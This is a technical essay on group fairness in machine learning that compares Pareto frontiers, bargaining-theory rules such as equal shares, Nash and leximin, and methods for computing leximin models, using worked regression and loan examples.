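Each model corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its group risks. These points form the risk set, and the Pareto optimal ones make up the Pareto frontier. Bargaining theory usually assumes that the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Risk sets often aren't convex. For example, in the one-feature regression from the earlier sections, with slopes of 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, each line θx gives one point, and the points form a curve.

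A designer could reach the points between two models' risk vectors by choosing one of the models at random. In the regression, suppose she tosses a coin between the two group-optimal lines. Each group then has no regret half the time and a regret of 0.56 the other half, so its expected regret is 0.28. The average of the two lines, θ = 0.625, gives each group a regret of only 0.14, so it is better for both groups than the point the coin toss adds to the risk set.

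Han and colleagues prove that randomly mixing models adds no new Pareto optimal points, provided that the loss is convex and the model class is convex and compact. A convex class contains every average of its models. Compactness, together with some technical conditions, ensures that a best model exists, rather than only a sequence of models that get closer and closer to one. If no single model exactly matches the expected risks of a random mixture, the averaged model still gives each group at most its risk under the mixture, by convexity. The two risk vectors must differ, so at least one group does strictly better, and the mixture is not Pareto optimal. Results from bargaining theory that select a Pareto optimal point can therefore apply even though the risk set is not convex.

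If the loss is strictly convex, as squared loss is, averaging two different predictions gives a strictly lower loss than the average of their losses. Han and colleagues show that every weakly Pareto optimal model is then fully Pareto optimal. The tie at the start of this section could not arise with such a loss. Averaging the two tied models would give groups A and B more than 40% and group C more than 70%, so 40% would not be the best attainable smallest share. Only one model can then be maximin, and it is also the leximin model.

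The proof also requires the two models to make different predictions for some people in every group. Suppose a model predicts spending as θ × salary + w × commission. Groups A and B earn only salaries, with slopes of 1 and 0.25, and group C earns only commission, with a slope of 1. The baseline predicts 0, and each type of income is scaled to have a mean square of 1 in the groups that earn it. Maximin relative improvement sets θ to 0.4, which gives groups A and B 64% each. But it allows any w from 0.4 to 1.6, because w does not affect groups A and B, and every value in this range gives group C at least 64%. Leximin selects w = 1, the only value that gives group C its full improvement.

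The minimax rule has the same problem. If the noise variance is 1 in every group, groups A and B have a risk of 1.14 at the minimax solution, and the rule accepts any w that keeps group C's risk at or below 1.14. Every minimax model except the one with w = 1 is dominated, even though all three group losses are convex. This contradicts the statement by Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, that convex group losses make every minimax model Pareto optimal. Han and colleagues avoid the problem in linear regression by requiring that any change in the coefficients alters some predictions in every group.

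Convexity also makes the frontier simple to find. A model that minimises a weighted average of the group risks, with a positive weight on each group, is always Pareto optimal. Under convexity, varying the weights traces out the whole frontier, although some points at its edge may require a weight of zero. For the loan applicants, a weight of μ on group A and 1 − μ on group B gives a repayment probability of q = 0.9μ + 0.6(1 − μ). The minimax choice, q = 0.6, puts no weight on group A. Han and colleagues traced the frontiers in their census data by fitting a regression at each of 10,001 weights.

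### When averaging is not possible

A yes-or-no classifier has no average, since there is no answer halfway between approving and refusing a loan. Suppose a lender has only three classifiers, with these error rates:

| Classifier | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Z | 0.28 | 0.28 |

All three are Pareto optimal, and the minimax rule selects Z. But a lender minimizing weighted average error would not choose Z under any weights. Z's weighted average error is always 0.28, while the better of X and Y always has a weighted average of 0.25 or less.

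If the lender tosses a coin between X and Y for each applicant, both groups have an expected error rate of 0.25, which beats Z. With zero-one loss, randomising can therefore create new Pareto optimal points and remove old ones. It makes the set of expected risks convex, so weights can again reach every Pareto optimal point. However, two identical applicants can get different answers. Randomising also doesn't break ties. A coin toss between the two models at the start of this section would give shares of 40%, 40% and 70%, which the second model still dominates, so the designer would still need leximin.

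Neural networks raise a different difficulty, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't generally average their predictions. Martinez and colleagues treat networks as a convex class anyway, since a large enough network can approximate the average of any two others. This is a reasonable idealisation, but it doesn't hold for networks of a fixed size. A designer who needs the average can run both networks and average their outputs, though this takes more computation. With a convex loss, each group's risk is then no higher than its expected risk if one of the two networks were chosen at random.

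Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, use a very simple network to show how minimising a weighted sum of losses can miss Pareto optimal points. The network performs several prediction tasks, whose losses play the same role as group risks. The tasks share one layer, and each has its own final step. If the shared layer has fewer units than there are tasks, the tasks compete for it. With three tasks and one shared unit, the attainable results form four curved surfaces. In their illustration, the balanced Pareto optimal point lies in a valley where three of these surfaces meet, and no weighting of the losses leads to it. Their proposed remedy is also to randomise.

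If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task reaches its own optimum at once. The frontier is then a single point, and any positive weights lead to it. A model with more parameters than data points may also fit every group's training data perfectly, leaving no conflict between groups until the model is applied to new people. The risks in such models may also not be strictly convex, because many parameter settings give the same risks. Han and colleagues leave this case open.

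### Why equal shares can fail for three groups

With two groups, under the convexity conditions, the maximin model gives both groups the same share and is Pareto optimal, so requiring equal shares does not rule out Pareto optimality.

With three groups, the equal-share line can miss the frontier. In the regression, a third group with a slope of 0.5 gets 96% when the other two get 64%. The only regression line that gives all three the same share is the flat baseline, θ = 0, where every share is zero. A designer who insisted on equal shares would have to give up all the improvement because the third group gains a larger share than the other two.

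Roth (1979), in *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games*, uses an even starker example on the way to proving that no rule for three or more parties can have all the properties that single out the equal-share rule for two. In terms of groups, suppose the designer has a baseline and two other models. One gives groups A and C all their available improvement and group B nothing. The other gives groups B and C everything and group A nothing. The designer may choose among the three at random, using the first model with probability s and the second with probability t. The shares are then

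(s, t, s + t)

The three groups can be equal only if s and t are both zero, which leaves every group at the baseline. Maximin sets s and t to one half and gives the groups 50%, 50% and 100%.

The equal-share outcome isn't even weakly Pareto optimal, since every group could gain at once. Roth points out that it would be weakly Pareto optimal if the parties could throw benefits away. Here, the designer could do that by deliberately worsening group C's predictions until all three groups had 50%, which would be levelling down. Maximin lets group C keep the extra 50%, because this doesn't make the other groups worse off.

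### How fairness methods leave the frontier

Fairness methods often minimise the average loss plus a penalty for unfairness. If the penalty is large, the chosen model may be worse for every group than another available model, because it scores better on the measure of unfairness. Tanji and colleagues demonstrate this with logistic regression on three samples of US employment data, with men and women as the groups. Their penalty targets individual fairness, which broadly means treating similar people similarly. As they increased the penalty, the models moved well away from the Pareto frontier of group losses in all three samples.

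The BADR method searches only along the Pareto frontier. At the lower level, it fits a model that minimises a weighted average of the group losses. At the upper level, it adjusts the weights to reduce the designer's chosen measure of unfairness. If the group losses are strongly convex, a somewhat stronger condition than strict convexity, every set of weights gives a Pareto optimal model, so the method can't reduce unfairness by making things worse for everyone.

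Restricting the search to the frontier may exclude a penalised model that scores better on the unfairness measure. Whether a better score justifies leaving the frontier depends on the measure. Narrowing the gap between group losses is a poor reason to make both groups worse off. Improving individual fairness is a better reason, because group averages don't show whether similar people get similar predictions.

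Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, treat the gap between two groups' errors as a third objective. A model is on their frontier unless another does at least as well on both groups' errors and on the gap, and better on at least one of the three. For the loan applicants, whose risks are equal only at q = 0.5, this definition puts every q from 0.5 to 0.9 on the frontier. Models with q below 0.6 qualify only because they narrow the gap, since raising q would lower both groups' risks. In the linear regressions that Fallah and colleagues study, if the groups' noise levels are similar enough, the model with equal errors lies between the two group optima, and their frontier is the same as the frontier of group risks. They also show that a model fitted to limited data misses its target on the frontier, which can raise one group's error while lowering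 the other's.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, use two other objectives to score rules for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a bank should grant a loan: the decision-maker's gain and a measure of fairness calculated from each group's average benefit. They prove that when rules may treat the groups differently, every Pareto optimal rule applies a separate cutoff to each group. The bank usually lends to people whose probability of repaying is above their group's cutoff, but under some fairness measures it lends only to people below it.

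A small calculation shows how this strange result can arise. In one of Wilms and Heitz's examples, the bank gains 1 from a loan that the borrower repays and loses 0.5 from a default. Suppose also that borrowers gain 1 from a loan they repay and lose 1 from one they don't, and that the bank must reduce one group's average benefit to match another's. The bank first lends to riskier applicants, because that is the cheapest way to reduce the benefit. If that isn't enough, it has to refuse people who would have benefited. Refusing someone who is certain to repay costs the bank 1 and reduces the group's total benefit by 1. Refusing someone with a 60% chance of repaying costs the bank 0.4 but reduces the benefit by only 0.2. Reducing the benefit by 1 would take five such refusals and cost the bank 2, so it turns away its safest applicants first.

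That rule is Pareto optimal for the bank's profit and the gap between groups, but not for the groups' own benefits, since lending to those safe applicants would help one group without affecting the other.

### What Pareto optimality leaves open

Even when the objectives are the group risks, Pareto optimality is little help in choosing a model. In the two-group regression, every slope from 0.25 to 1 is Pareto optimal, including θ = 1, which fits group A perfectly and gives group B a share of −800%. The flat baseline harms neither group but is not Pareto optimal, because a slope of 0.25 is better for both. A designer who wants a Pareto optimal model that harms neither group can use leximin on relative improvements with the baseline in the class.

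A model is also Pareto optimal only relative to the models and features available. Martinez and colleagues show that, with an unrestricted model class and standard losses, the frontier shrinks to a single point when the groups share the same link between features and outcome or when the features separate the groups. These are the two cases from the first section where one model can suit everyone. Suppose the lender starts recording a feature that fully separates its two groups of applicants. The model can then predict 90% for one group and 60% for the other, with risks of 0.09 and 0.24, and every shared value of q that used to be Pareto optimal is now dominated. The old model was Pareto optimal for the features it had, but that was no evidence that the lender had collected the right data. The new feature may still be unacceptable if it simply stands in for race or sex.

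Whether a model is Pareto optimal also depends on how people are grouped. A model that is Pareto optimal for large groups is also Pareto optimal for the subgroups within them, because a change that helped one subgroup and hurt none would help the larger group it belongs to. Dividing people more finely can therefore add Pareto optimal models but never remove any. Suppose group B consists of two equal halves with slopes of 0.75 and −0.25, as in the previous section. If the halves are counted separately, the Pareto optimal slopes run from −0.25 to 1, so the flat baseline becomes Pareto optimal even though no prediction has changed.

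## Why divide gains in proportion? The case from bargaining theory

Many models are usually Pareto optimal, so a designer still has to choose among them. The main argument for giving every group the same share of its available improvement comes from bargaining theory, a branch of economics that studies how to choose among such options when the parties want different things.

Han and colleagues treat each group as a party to a negotiation. A group's utility is its risk with the sign reversed, so that more is better. The baseline is the disagreement point, and each group's best achievable risk sets its ideal payoff. A bargaining rule selects one outcome based on the available outcomes and the baseline.

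Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, says such a rule can be read as a prediction of what real negotiators will do or as advice to an arbitrator. The second reading fits machine learning better, because the groups never negotiate and the designer decides for them. Howard Raiffa, who proposed the equal-share rule for two parties in 1953, also had an arbitrator in mind, according to Roth.

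The usual way to defend a rule is to list properties a good rule should have, called axioms, and prove that only one rule has them all. The case for that rule is then as convincing as the axioms are.

### Four axioms for two groups

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* that Raiffa's rule is the only two-party bargaining rule that satisfies a set of four axioms.

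The first axiom is Pareto optimality, which rules out choosing a dominated model.

Symmetry means that if swapping the two groups would leave the set of available outcomes unchanged, both groups must do equally well. The rule can't favour a group because of its name or size, so a group of a hundred people counts as much as a group of a million. Anyone who thinks size should matter has to drop this axiom, and Kıbrıs describes weighted rules that do so.

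Scale invariance means that the chosen model stays the same if the designer multiplies all of one group's losses by a positive number or adds a constant to them.

Individual monotonicity applies when the designer adds models to the class. If the baseline and group B's best achievable risk stay the same, group A's risk must not go up, and likewise with the groups reversed. The idea is that a group shouldn't be worse off because the designer has more options, at least when the other group's best achievable risk hasn't fallen.

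### Why the axioms force equal shares

This proof follows Kıbrıs, with shares of available improvement in place of utilities. It assumes that the designer can randomize between outcomes.

1. Measure each group's outcome as a share, so that the baseline is (0, 0) and each group's best is 1. By scale invariance, this doesn't affect which model the rule selects.
2. Let (ρ*, ρ*) be the best outcome that gives both groups the same share. Imagine for a moment that the designer has only four outcomes to mix: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (ρ*, ρ*). Swapping the groups leaves this set unchanged, so by symmetry they must get equal shares. By Pareto optimality, the rule must then select (ρ*, ρ*).
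3. Now put back all the other outcomes. The baseline and each group's best share are the same as before, so by individual monotonicity neither group can end up with less than ρ*.
4. In the full set, no outcome gives one group more than ρ* without giving the other less. The rule must therefore still select (ρ*, ρ*).

Step 2 needs the outcome (1, 0), in which group A gets its largest possible gain and group B stays at the baseline, but that outcome may not exist. In the one-feature regression from the earlier sections, with slopes of 1 and 0.25 and a flat baseline, group A's best line gives group B −800% of its largest possible gain.

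Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule avoids the problem by using the restricted targets described earlier, which give θ = 0.36 instead of Han and colleagues' 0.40. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (Thomson, 2022) lists the version with unrestricted targets as a separate rule, the Kalai–Rosenthal solution, after *Arbitration of two-party disputes under ignorance* (Kalai and Rosenthal, 1978).

The proof is easy to repair for two groups. If the designer also imagines outcomes that leave a group below the baseline, we can replace (1, 0) and (0, 1) in step 2 with (1, −M) and (−M, 1) for some large M. The rest of the proof still holds, so the four axioms also support Han and colleagues' version, as long as "best achievable risk" means the best in the whole class.

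### Nash's rule and the dispute over monotonicity

John Nash had proposed a different rule in 1950, which selects the model that maximizes the product of the groups' gains over the baseline. In the regression, group A gains 2θ − θ² and group B gains 0.5θ − θ². The product is largest at θ ≈ 0.32, where group A gets 54% of its available improvement and group B gets 92%.

Nash's rule is also Pareto optimal, symmetric and scale invariant. Doubling one group's gains doubles every model's product of gains, so the same model still has the largest product. For the fourth axiom, Nash replaced monotonicity with the requirement that the choice stay the same if the designer removes only models that weren't chosen. Kıbrıs calls this contraction independence, and its older name is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

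Suppose a lender has three yes-or-no classifiers and may choose among them at random. The first gives group A all its available improvement and group B none, the second does the reverse, and the third gives each group 70%. Both rules select the third. The lender then develops a fourth classifier that gives group A 100% and group B 65%.

| | Group A's share | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules, before | 70% | 70% |
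| Nash, after | 100% | 65% |
| Equal shares, after | 74% | 74% |

Under Nash's rule, group B loses five percentage points because the lender has found a better classifier, although the best result available to group A hasn't changed. This violates individual monotonicity. Under the equal-share rule, the lender uses the new classifier about 74% of the time and group B's favourite classifier the rest of the time, so both groups gain. A defender of Nash's rule can reply that it gives group A 26 points more than the equal-share rule, and group B only nine fewer.

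The equal-share rule also has a drawback: allowing more models can leave a group worse off. Suppose a regulator has capped the slope in the regression at 0.5. Under this cap, group A's best slope is 0.5, and the two groups' shares are equal at θ = 0.36. If the regulator lifts the cap, group A's best slope becomes 1 and the solution moves to θ = 0.40. Group B's share falls from 79% to 64%, even though the cap already allowed its best slope.

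This doesn't violate individual monotonicity, because the axiom guarantees group B nothing when group A's best improves. Group B still has a good reason to oppose lifting the cap, so Han and colleagues go too far when they describe the axiom as guaranteeing that richer model classes leave no group worse off.

The same example in reverse shows why the rule fails contraction independence. If the regulator introduces the cap, the designer moves from 0.40 to 0.36, although the cap still allows 0.40 and nobody was going to use a slope above 0.5. Nash's rule selects 0.32 with or without the cap.

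Which behaviour is more reasonable depends on whether removed options should count. Thomson reports that Luce and Raiffa criticised Nash's axiom in 1957 because removing options can favour one party, and the agreement should then arguably move in that party's favour. Their argument seems right when a group could reasonably have hoped for the removed options. It is less convincing for a slope of 1, which group B could never have accepted.

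### Equal gains and equal losses

Two other rules compare the groups in raw units. Kalai's egalitarian rule (*Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, 1977) gives every party the same gain over the baseline; the corresponding learning criterion is maximin explained variance. The equal-loss rule, which Youngsub Chun proposed in 1988, gives every party the same regret and corresponds to minimax regret.

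| Rule | Chosen θ | Group A's share | Group B's share | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.40 | 64% | 64% | Contraction independence |
| Nash | 0.32 | 54% | 92% | Individual monotonicity |
| Egalitarian (maximin version) | 0.25 | 44% | 100% | Scale invariance |
| Equal loss | 0.625 | 86% | −125% | Scale invariance and the no-harm guarantee |

The egalitarian rule gives up scale invariance but has a stronger kind of monotonicity. When the set of outcomes grows, no party loses, even if another party's best possible outcome has improved. Han and colleagues suggest that a designer who cares most about this property should use the egalitarian rule. The equal-loss rule has a similar property, but only when every party's best possible outcome stays the same.

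However, strong monotonicity can require withholding a gain from one group even when the other would not benefit. Suppose the only alternative to the baseline lowers group A's risk by 0.05 and group B's by 0.01. A designer who maximises the smallest gain adopts it. If a new model then becomes available that lowers both risks by 0.02 from the baseline, the designer switches, and group A's risk rises by 0.03. The egalitarian rule prevents this only by limiting group A's initial gain to 0.01, which is levelling down. Kıbrıs notes that the rule is only weakly Pareto optimal in general. A designer who lets group A keep its extra gain therefore loses the protection of strong monotonicity.

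Requiring equal gains can greatly reduce the total gain from trade. Babaioff, Feng and Manaker Morag (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms*, study a seller who doesn't know what a buyer would pay. In one case, the seller can expect to earn at most 1 at any price, so if the buyer and the seller must gain equally, their total expected gain is at most 2, even when the possible total is far larger.

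They require each side to get the same fraction of its ideal instead. Suppose the item is worth nothing to the seller and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. At a price of 0.2, the seller expects to gain 0.16 out of a possible 0.25 and the buyer 0.32 out of a possible 0.50. Each gets 64%, and together they get 96% of the largest possible total. Babaioff and colleagues prove that a mechanism with equal fractions can always secure at least half of the best total any workable mechanism could achieve, and that no higher share can be guaranteed.

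The earlier 1/m bound has a similar consequence for two groups sharing a model. With restricted targets, each group gets at least half of its target, so the total gain is at least half of what any harmless model could achieve.

### Roth's impossibility result and Imai's way out

Roth proved that for three or more parties, no rule can be Pareto optimal, symmetric and monotonic, even if monotonicity is required only when each party's best possible outcome stays the same. The proof doesn't use scale invariance, so dropping that requirement wouldn't make such a rule possible.

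In the example with two models, group C gets 100% under both, while groups A and B compete. Every Pareto optimal outcome is a mixture of the two models, so group C gets 100% in all of them.

We now enlarge the set of outcomes to include every combination in which no group gets more than 100% and the three shares add up to at most 200%. The original outcomes all meet these conditions. The groups are interchangeable in the new set, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by Pareto optimality those shares are 67%. Group C's share falls from 100% to 67% even though the designer has more options and each group's best is still 100%.

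The larger set changes group C's position. In the original set, group C could gain without reducing the other groups' gains. In the larger set, groups A and B could both have 100% if group C had nothing, so all three now compete.

Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, avoided the impossibility result by weakening monotonicity. His version protects a group only when the combinations available to the other groups, ignoring that group, stay the same. In Roth's example, groups A and B can now both have 100%, which was impossible before, so the weaker axiom does not protect group C.

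Imai also added a limited form of contraction independence, which requires that the choice stay the same if the designer removes some outcomes but leaves the baseline, each group's best and the chosen outcome in place. Leximin on the groups' shares is the only rule that satisfies these two axioms together with Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance.

So leximin has an axiomatic defence for any number of groups, but a weaker one than for two. It gives groups A, B and C 50%, 50% and 100% in Roth's smaller set and 67% each in the larger one. Group C does worse in the larger set, so a designer cannot truthfully tell every group that better technology can only help it.

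Imai's theorem also assumes that parties can throw gains away. If a risk vector is available, then so is any vector with higher risks, up to the baseline. Models don't work like this, because the class may contain no model with exactly those higher risks. Han and colleagues prove that when the class contains the baseline, adding the imaginary risk vectors makes no difference to the leximin solution:

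- Every vector added is worse for at least one group than some real vector, and better for none. Leximin always selects a Pareto optimal vector, so it never selects an imaginary one.
- Under the real leximin solution, no group's risk is above its baseline risk. Cutting the set off at the baseline therefore can't remove the solution.

The designer never has to make anyone's predictions worse on purpose. But the second step holds each group's target fixed, which leaves the gap described in the discussion of reference points.

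### Scale invariance covers only linear rescaling

Kıbrıs illustrates scale invariance with an example in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff, t, between 0 and 1. The candidate's payoff is t, the EU's is 1 − t, and both get nothing if the talks fail. All the rules he covers in detail select a tariff of 0.5. If the EU's payoff doubles to 2(1 − t), Nash's rule and the equal-share rule still select 0.5, but the egalitarian rule moves to 0.67. If the candidate's payoff becomes the square root of t instead, the equal-share rule moves to 0.38 and Nash's rule to 0.33. Scale invariance doesn't cover this second change, because taking a square root isn't a linear rescaling.

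The same thing can happen with an ordinary measure of error. Suppose a group's mean squared error is 4 under the baseline, 1 under its own best model and 2.25 under the chosen model. Its share is 1.75 / 3, or 58%. Many practitioners report the square root of this error because it is in the same units as the outcome. The three figures are then 2, 1 and 1.5, and the share falls to 50%, even though the predictions are identical and both measures rank the models in the same order for that group.

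The choice of model can change as well. In the regression, noise doesn't affect the squared-error solution, θ = 0.40 with a guaranteed share of 64%, but it does affect the solution under root mean squared error:

| Noise variance in group A | Noise variance in group B | Chosen θ | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 61% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 44% |

Han and colleagues use squared error for regression in their theory but describe the group risks in their census graphs as root mean squared errors. Any statement of a guaranteed share should therefore specify the exact measure of error as well as the baseline.

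Some bargaining rules choose the same model under any rescaling that preserves each group's ranking of the models. With two groups, the only such rules either let one group dictate the outcome or always select the disagreement point, according to a 1969 theorem by Lloyd Shapley that Kıbrıs reports. A designer with two groups therefore has to decide which loss best reflects the harm that errors do. For three groups, Shapley gave a symmetric and efficient rule of this kind, which *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*, by Safra and Samet, extends to any larger number.

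### Ignoring units means ignoring need

In bargaining theory, scale invariance holds because utilities represent a person's preferences among outcomes, including gambles, and multiplying all of that person's utilities by ten represents the same preferences. Comparing one person's units with another's is therefore meaningless without further information. Group risks are different because a designer can compare missed diagnoses across groups.

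Suppose the best possible model for group A would prevent one missed diagnosis per thousand patients, and the best for group B would prevent 100. A hospital has two models to choose from. The first gives each group 50% of its available improvement, and the second gives group A 40% and group B 90%. The equal-share rule selects the first model, even though the second would lead to 0.1 more missed diagnoses per thousand patients in group A and 40 fewer in group B.

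Nash's rule selects the second model whether or not group B needs it more. If group A had the hundred preventable misses and group B had the one, switching to the second model would lose group A 10 diagnoses per thousand and gain group B 0.4, and the rule would still select it. No scale-invariant rule can distinguish the two situations, because the shares are the same in both.

*Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) argues that any theory of compromise requires comparing people's utilities. The equal-share rule also makes such a comparison. It treats each group's largest possible gain as equally important, whether that gain is one diagnosis per thousand or a hundred per thousand.

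Scale invariance is only one source of the problem. Kıbrıs notes that all the rules he reviews give the same solution to any two negotiations with the same possible payoffs and disagreement point, and that the economist John Roemer has criticised bargaining theory for this. So if the risks are the same, the solution is the same whether a group's illness is hard to detect or the hospital never collected the right data.

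### Gauthier's defence of equal concessions

The philosopher David Gauthier defended a closely related rule, minimax relative concession, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tries to derive moral principles from what rational, self-interested people would agree to. Each party begins by claiming the most it could get without leaving the others worse off than at the starting point. Its relative concession is the fraction of that claimed gain that it gives up. The parties then choose the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

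This is the same as maximising the smallest share of the restricted targets, so the regression's solution is again θ = 0.36, where each group gives up about 21%.

He argues that people can't all have what they claim, so someone has to concede, and a rational person won't concede more than necessary. If everyone is equally rational, nobody can expect another person to make a larger relative concession than they would make themselves. Measuring concessions as fractions avoids comparing one person's utility with another's.

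Gauthier also requires the starting point to exclude advantages that one party gained by making another worse off. This partly answers Roemer's complaint. If a hospital's old model performed badly for one group because the hospital had tuned it to benefit another, Gauthier would have a reason to reject it as the baseline.

Critics have questioned whether rational bargainers would settle on equal concessions. In the best-known model of haggling, two people take turns proposing a division until one accepts. Kıbrıs reports a proof by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) that the agreed division approaches Nash's solution as the two become more patient. Hervé Moulin designed a different procedure in 1984 that leads to the equal-share rule, so the outcome of rational bargaining depends on how the talks are organised. Gauthier later accepted Nash's solution for a time, but returned to a proportional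 principle in 2013.

Another objection is that Gauthier gives weight to claims that nobody expects to win. Each party opens by demanding everything, and the size of that demand affects what it finally gets. A sceptic will ask why an outcome the others would never choose should matter so much. This is the same disagreement as the one over the slope cap.

Predicting what bargainers will agree to matters less to a designer than it did to Gauthier. People seeking treatment or loans don't bargain over models, and most of them couldn't walk away if they did. The designer needs to know whether equal shares are fair, which a theorem about patient bargainers doesn't settle.

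### Choosing the axioms first

Most of the rules select Pareto optimal models, so none of them is better for every group than the others. Han and colleagues therefore treat the axioms as a guide, not as proof that one rule is best. The designer decides which properties matter most in the case at hand, and those properties determine the rule. Han and colleagues prefer relative improvement when groups differ a lot in predictability because it is scale invariant.

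But Nash's rule is scale invariant too, so differences in predictability don't help us choose between 64% for each group and the 54% and 92% that Nash's rule gives. The choice depends on whether the designer cares more about monotonicity or contraction independence. With two groups, the case for monotonicity is fairly strong, because it is hard to explain to a group why a better set of models has left it worse off when the best result the other group could get hasn't changed. With three or more groups, leximin can't always prevent this either, so Nash's rule is at much less of a disadvantage.

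## Can a leximin model be computed?

When there are three or more groups, leximin has two advantages over plain maximin. It always gives a Pareto optimal risk vector, and it is the only rule that satisfies Imai's axioms. But its definition depends on exact minima, and a computer usually finds only approximate ones. A small error at one level of leximin can make a large difference at a later level, whereas for most training objectives a small optimisation error makes the result only slightly worse.

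### Working in rounds

A designer who follows the level-by-level definition works in as many rounds as there are groups. In each round, the designer minimises the next-highest risk while keeping the higher risks at the minimum values already found, γ_1, γ_2 and so on.

In *Lexicographic Optimization*, Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024) call this one of the two standard methods for computing a leximin solution. Engineers used leximin early on to share bandwidth fairly in computer networks, and they often call the method progressive filling. If the designer solves every round exactly, the method finds a leximin solution whenever one exists.

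Diana and colleagues give an example with two classifiers and three groups, in which the designer may choose between the classifiers at random for each person. The classifier h_1 has error rates (0.5, 0.5, 0) on the three groups, and h_2 has error rates (0.5 + 2α, 0, 0.5), where α is any small number. The table uses α = 0.001.

| Model | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| h_1 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0 |
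| h_2 | 0.502 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Even mixture of h_1 and h_2 | 0.501 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only h_1 keeps the highest error down to 0.5, so h_1 is the exact leximin model. Suppose the designer overestimates γ_1 by 0.001. Then any mixture that uses h_2 at most half the time passes round one. Round two minimizes the second-highest error, and the even mixture achieves the minimum of 0.25. Only the even mixture remains for round three, so the third-highest error is 0.25 instead of 0.

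Misjudging group A's error rate by one mistake per thousand people has moved 25 mistakes per hundred from group B to group C. Many designers would prefer the even mixture anyway, since it halves group B's error rate and barely raises group A's. But group C could fairly object that its own error rate shouldn't depend on such a small difference in group A's.

The damage starts at the third level because an overestimate of γ_1 only widens the choice of models in round two. The second-highest error can therefore come out lower than it should, but not higher. The designer then imposes that lower value as a limit in round three, which can rule out the exact leximin model.

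### Which models count as approximately leximin?

A natural definition would accept a model if its j-th highest risk is within α of γ_j at every level j. The even mixture fails this test at the third level, even though the rounds produce it after an error of only α. An algorithm that makes small errors therefore isn't guaranteed to meet the definition.

Diana and colleagues relax the exact leximin requirement. They accept a model if, for some sequence of slacks no larger than α, it is an approximately correct answer in every round. The slacks can vary between rounds and between models. An exact leximin model always meets this relaxed requirement, and so does the even mixture.

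However, the definition constrains the risks much less. In the example, every mixture of h_1 and h_2 satisfies it, including h_2 itself, so group B's error rate could be anything from 0 to 0.5. If the slacks aren't negative, the highest risk is still within 2α of γ_1 and the second-highest is at most 2α above γ_2. From the third level on, the exact values no longer limit the risks.

The tolerance can also change the outcome in a way a designer might want. For the loan applicants, the minimax choice is q = 0.6, the best value for group B. With a tolerance of 0.0025, round one accepts any q up to 0.65, and round two picks 0.65 because it is the best of these for group A, whose risk falls by 0.0275. A designer could deliberately use the tolerance to stop one group from determining the whole outcome. Setting it would then mean deciding how much group B has to give up, and the designer should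 justify that choice to group B rather than accept the software's default.

A simple precaution is to run the rounds at several tolerances and compare the results. If the lower levels change a lot, the designer shouldn't promise anyone the exact figures.

### Replacing the j-th highest risk with sums

Even with a suitable definition, round two is hard to solve in its original form. Standard optimisation methods work well when the constraints are convex, which here means that averaging two acceptable models gives another acceptable model. A limit on the highest risk has this property if the loss is convex, but a limit on the second-highest risk doesn't. Diana and colleagues give the example of two models with error rates (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Each has a second-highest error of 0, but an even mixture of them has a second-highest error of 0.25.

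They solve this by limiting sums of risks instead. In round j, the designer considers every set of j groups, adds up the risks within each set, and minimises the largest total. Each total is convex because it is a sum of convex risks, and the largest of several convex functions is also convex.

The j groups with the highest risks have the largest total. The earlier rounds have fixed the total of the j − 1 highest risks at its minimum, so lowering the new total means lowering the j-th highest risk. Diana and colleagues prove that the two versions select exactly the same models when there is no slack, but they don't know precisely how the two are related when there is some.

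The three models from the first section show the sums at work.

| Model | Risks | Highest | Sum of two highest | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_1 | (0.30, 0.25, 0.10) | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| f_2 | (0.30, 0.25, 0.20) | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| f_3 | (0.15, 0.30, 0.22) | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

All three models tie in round one, and f_3 wins in round two, as it did when leximin compared the sorted lists directly. The sum of all three risks is lower for f_1, but round three includes only the models that remain after round two.

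The drawback is the number of sets. Three groups form seven non-empty sets, but the sixty groups made by combining race, sex and age bands form more than a billion billion.

There is a way around this, which Włodzimierz Ogryczak and Tomasz Śliwiński published in 2006 and Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023), in *Leximin Approximation*, build on. Written for risks, it uses the fact that the sum of the j highest risks equals the smallest value, over all numbers y, of

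j × y + Σ_g max(0, R_g(f) − y)

For risks of 0.42, 0.35 and 0.10 with j = 2, setting y = 0.35 gives 0.70 + 0.07 = 0.77, the sum of the two highest risks, and no other y gives a lower total. The optimiser can choose y along with the model, so each level adds one variable for y and one for each group. With sixty groups, all sixty levels together need about 7,000 constraints. For a linear regression with squared loss, an ordinary convex solver could handle each round directly.

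### A game between a learner and an auditor

Diana and colleagues deal with the huge number of sets in another way, which needs only a tool for ordinary training. They treat round j as a game. The learner chooses a model f and a proposed limit η_j on the sum of any j risks. The limits η_1 to η_(j−1) are already fixed from earlier rounds. The auditor gives a penalty weight λ_S to each set S of at most j groups, and the weights can add up to at most some number B. The learner tries to minimise, and the auditor to maximise,

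η_j + Σ_S λ_S × (the sum of the risks in S − the limit for sets of that size)

If a model breaks the limit for some set, the auditor can make this expression large by putting weight on that set. The learner therefore does best with a model that keeps η_j as low as possible while meeting, or nearly meeting, the limits.

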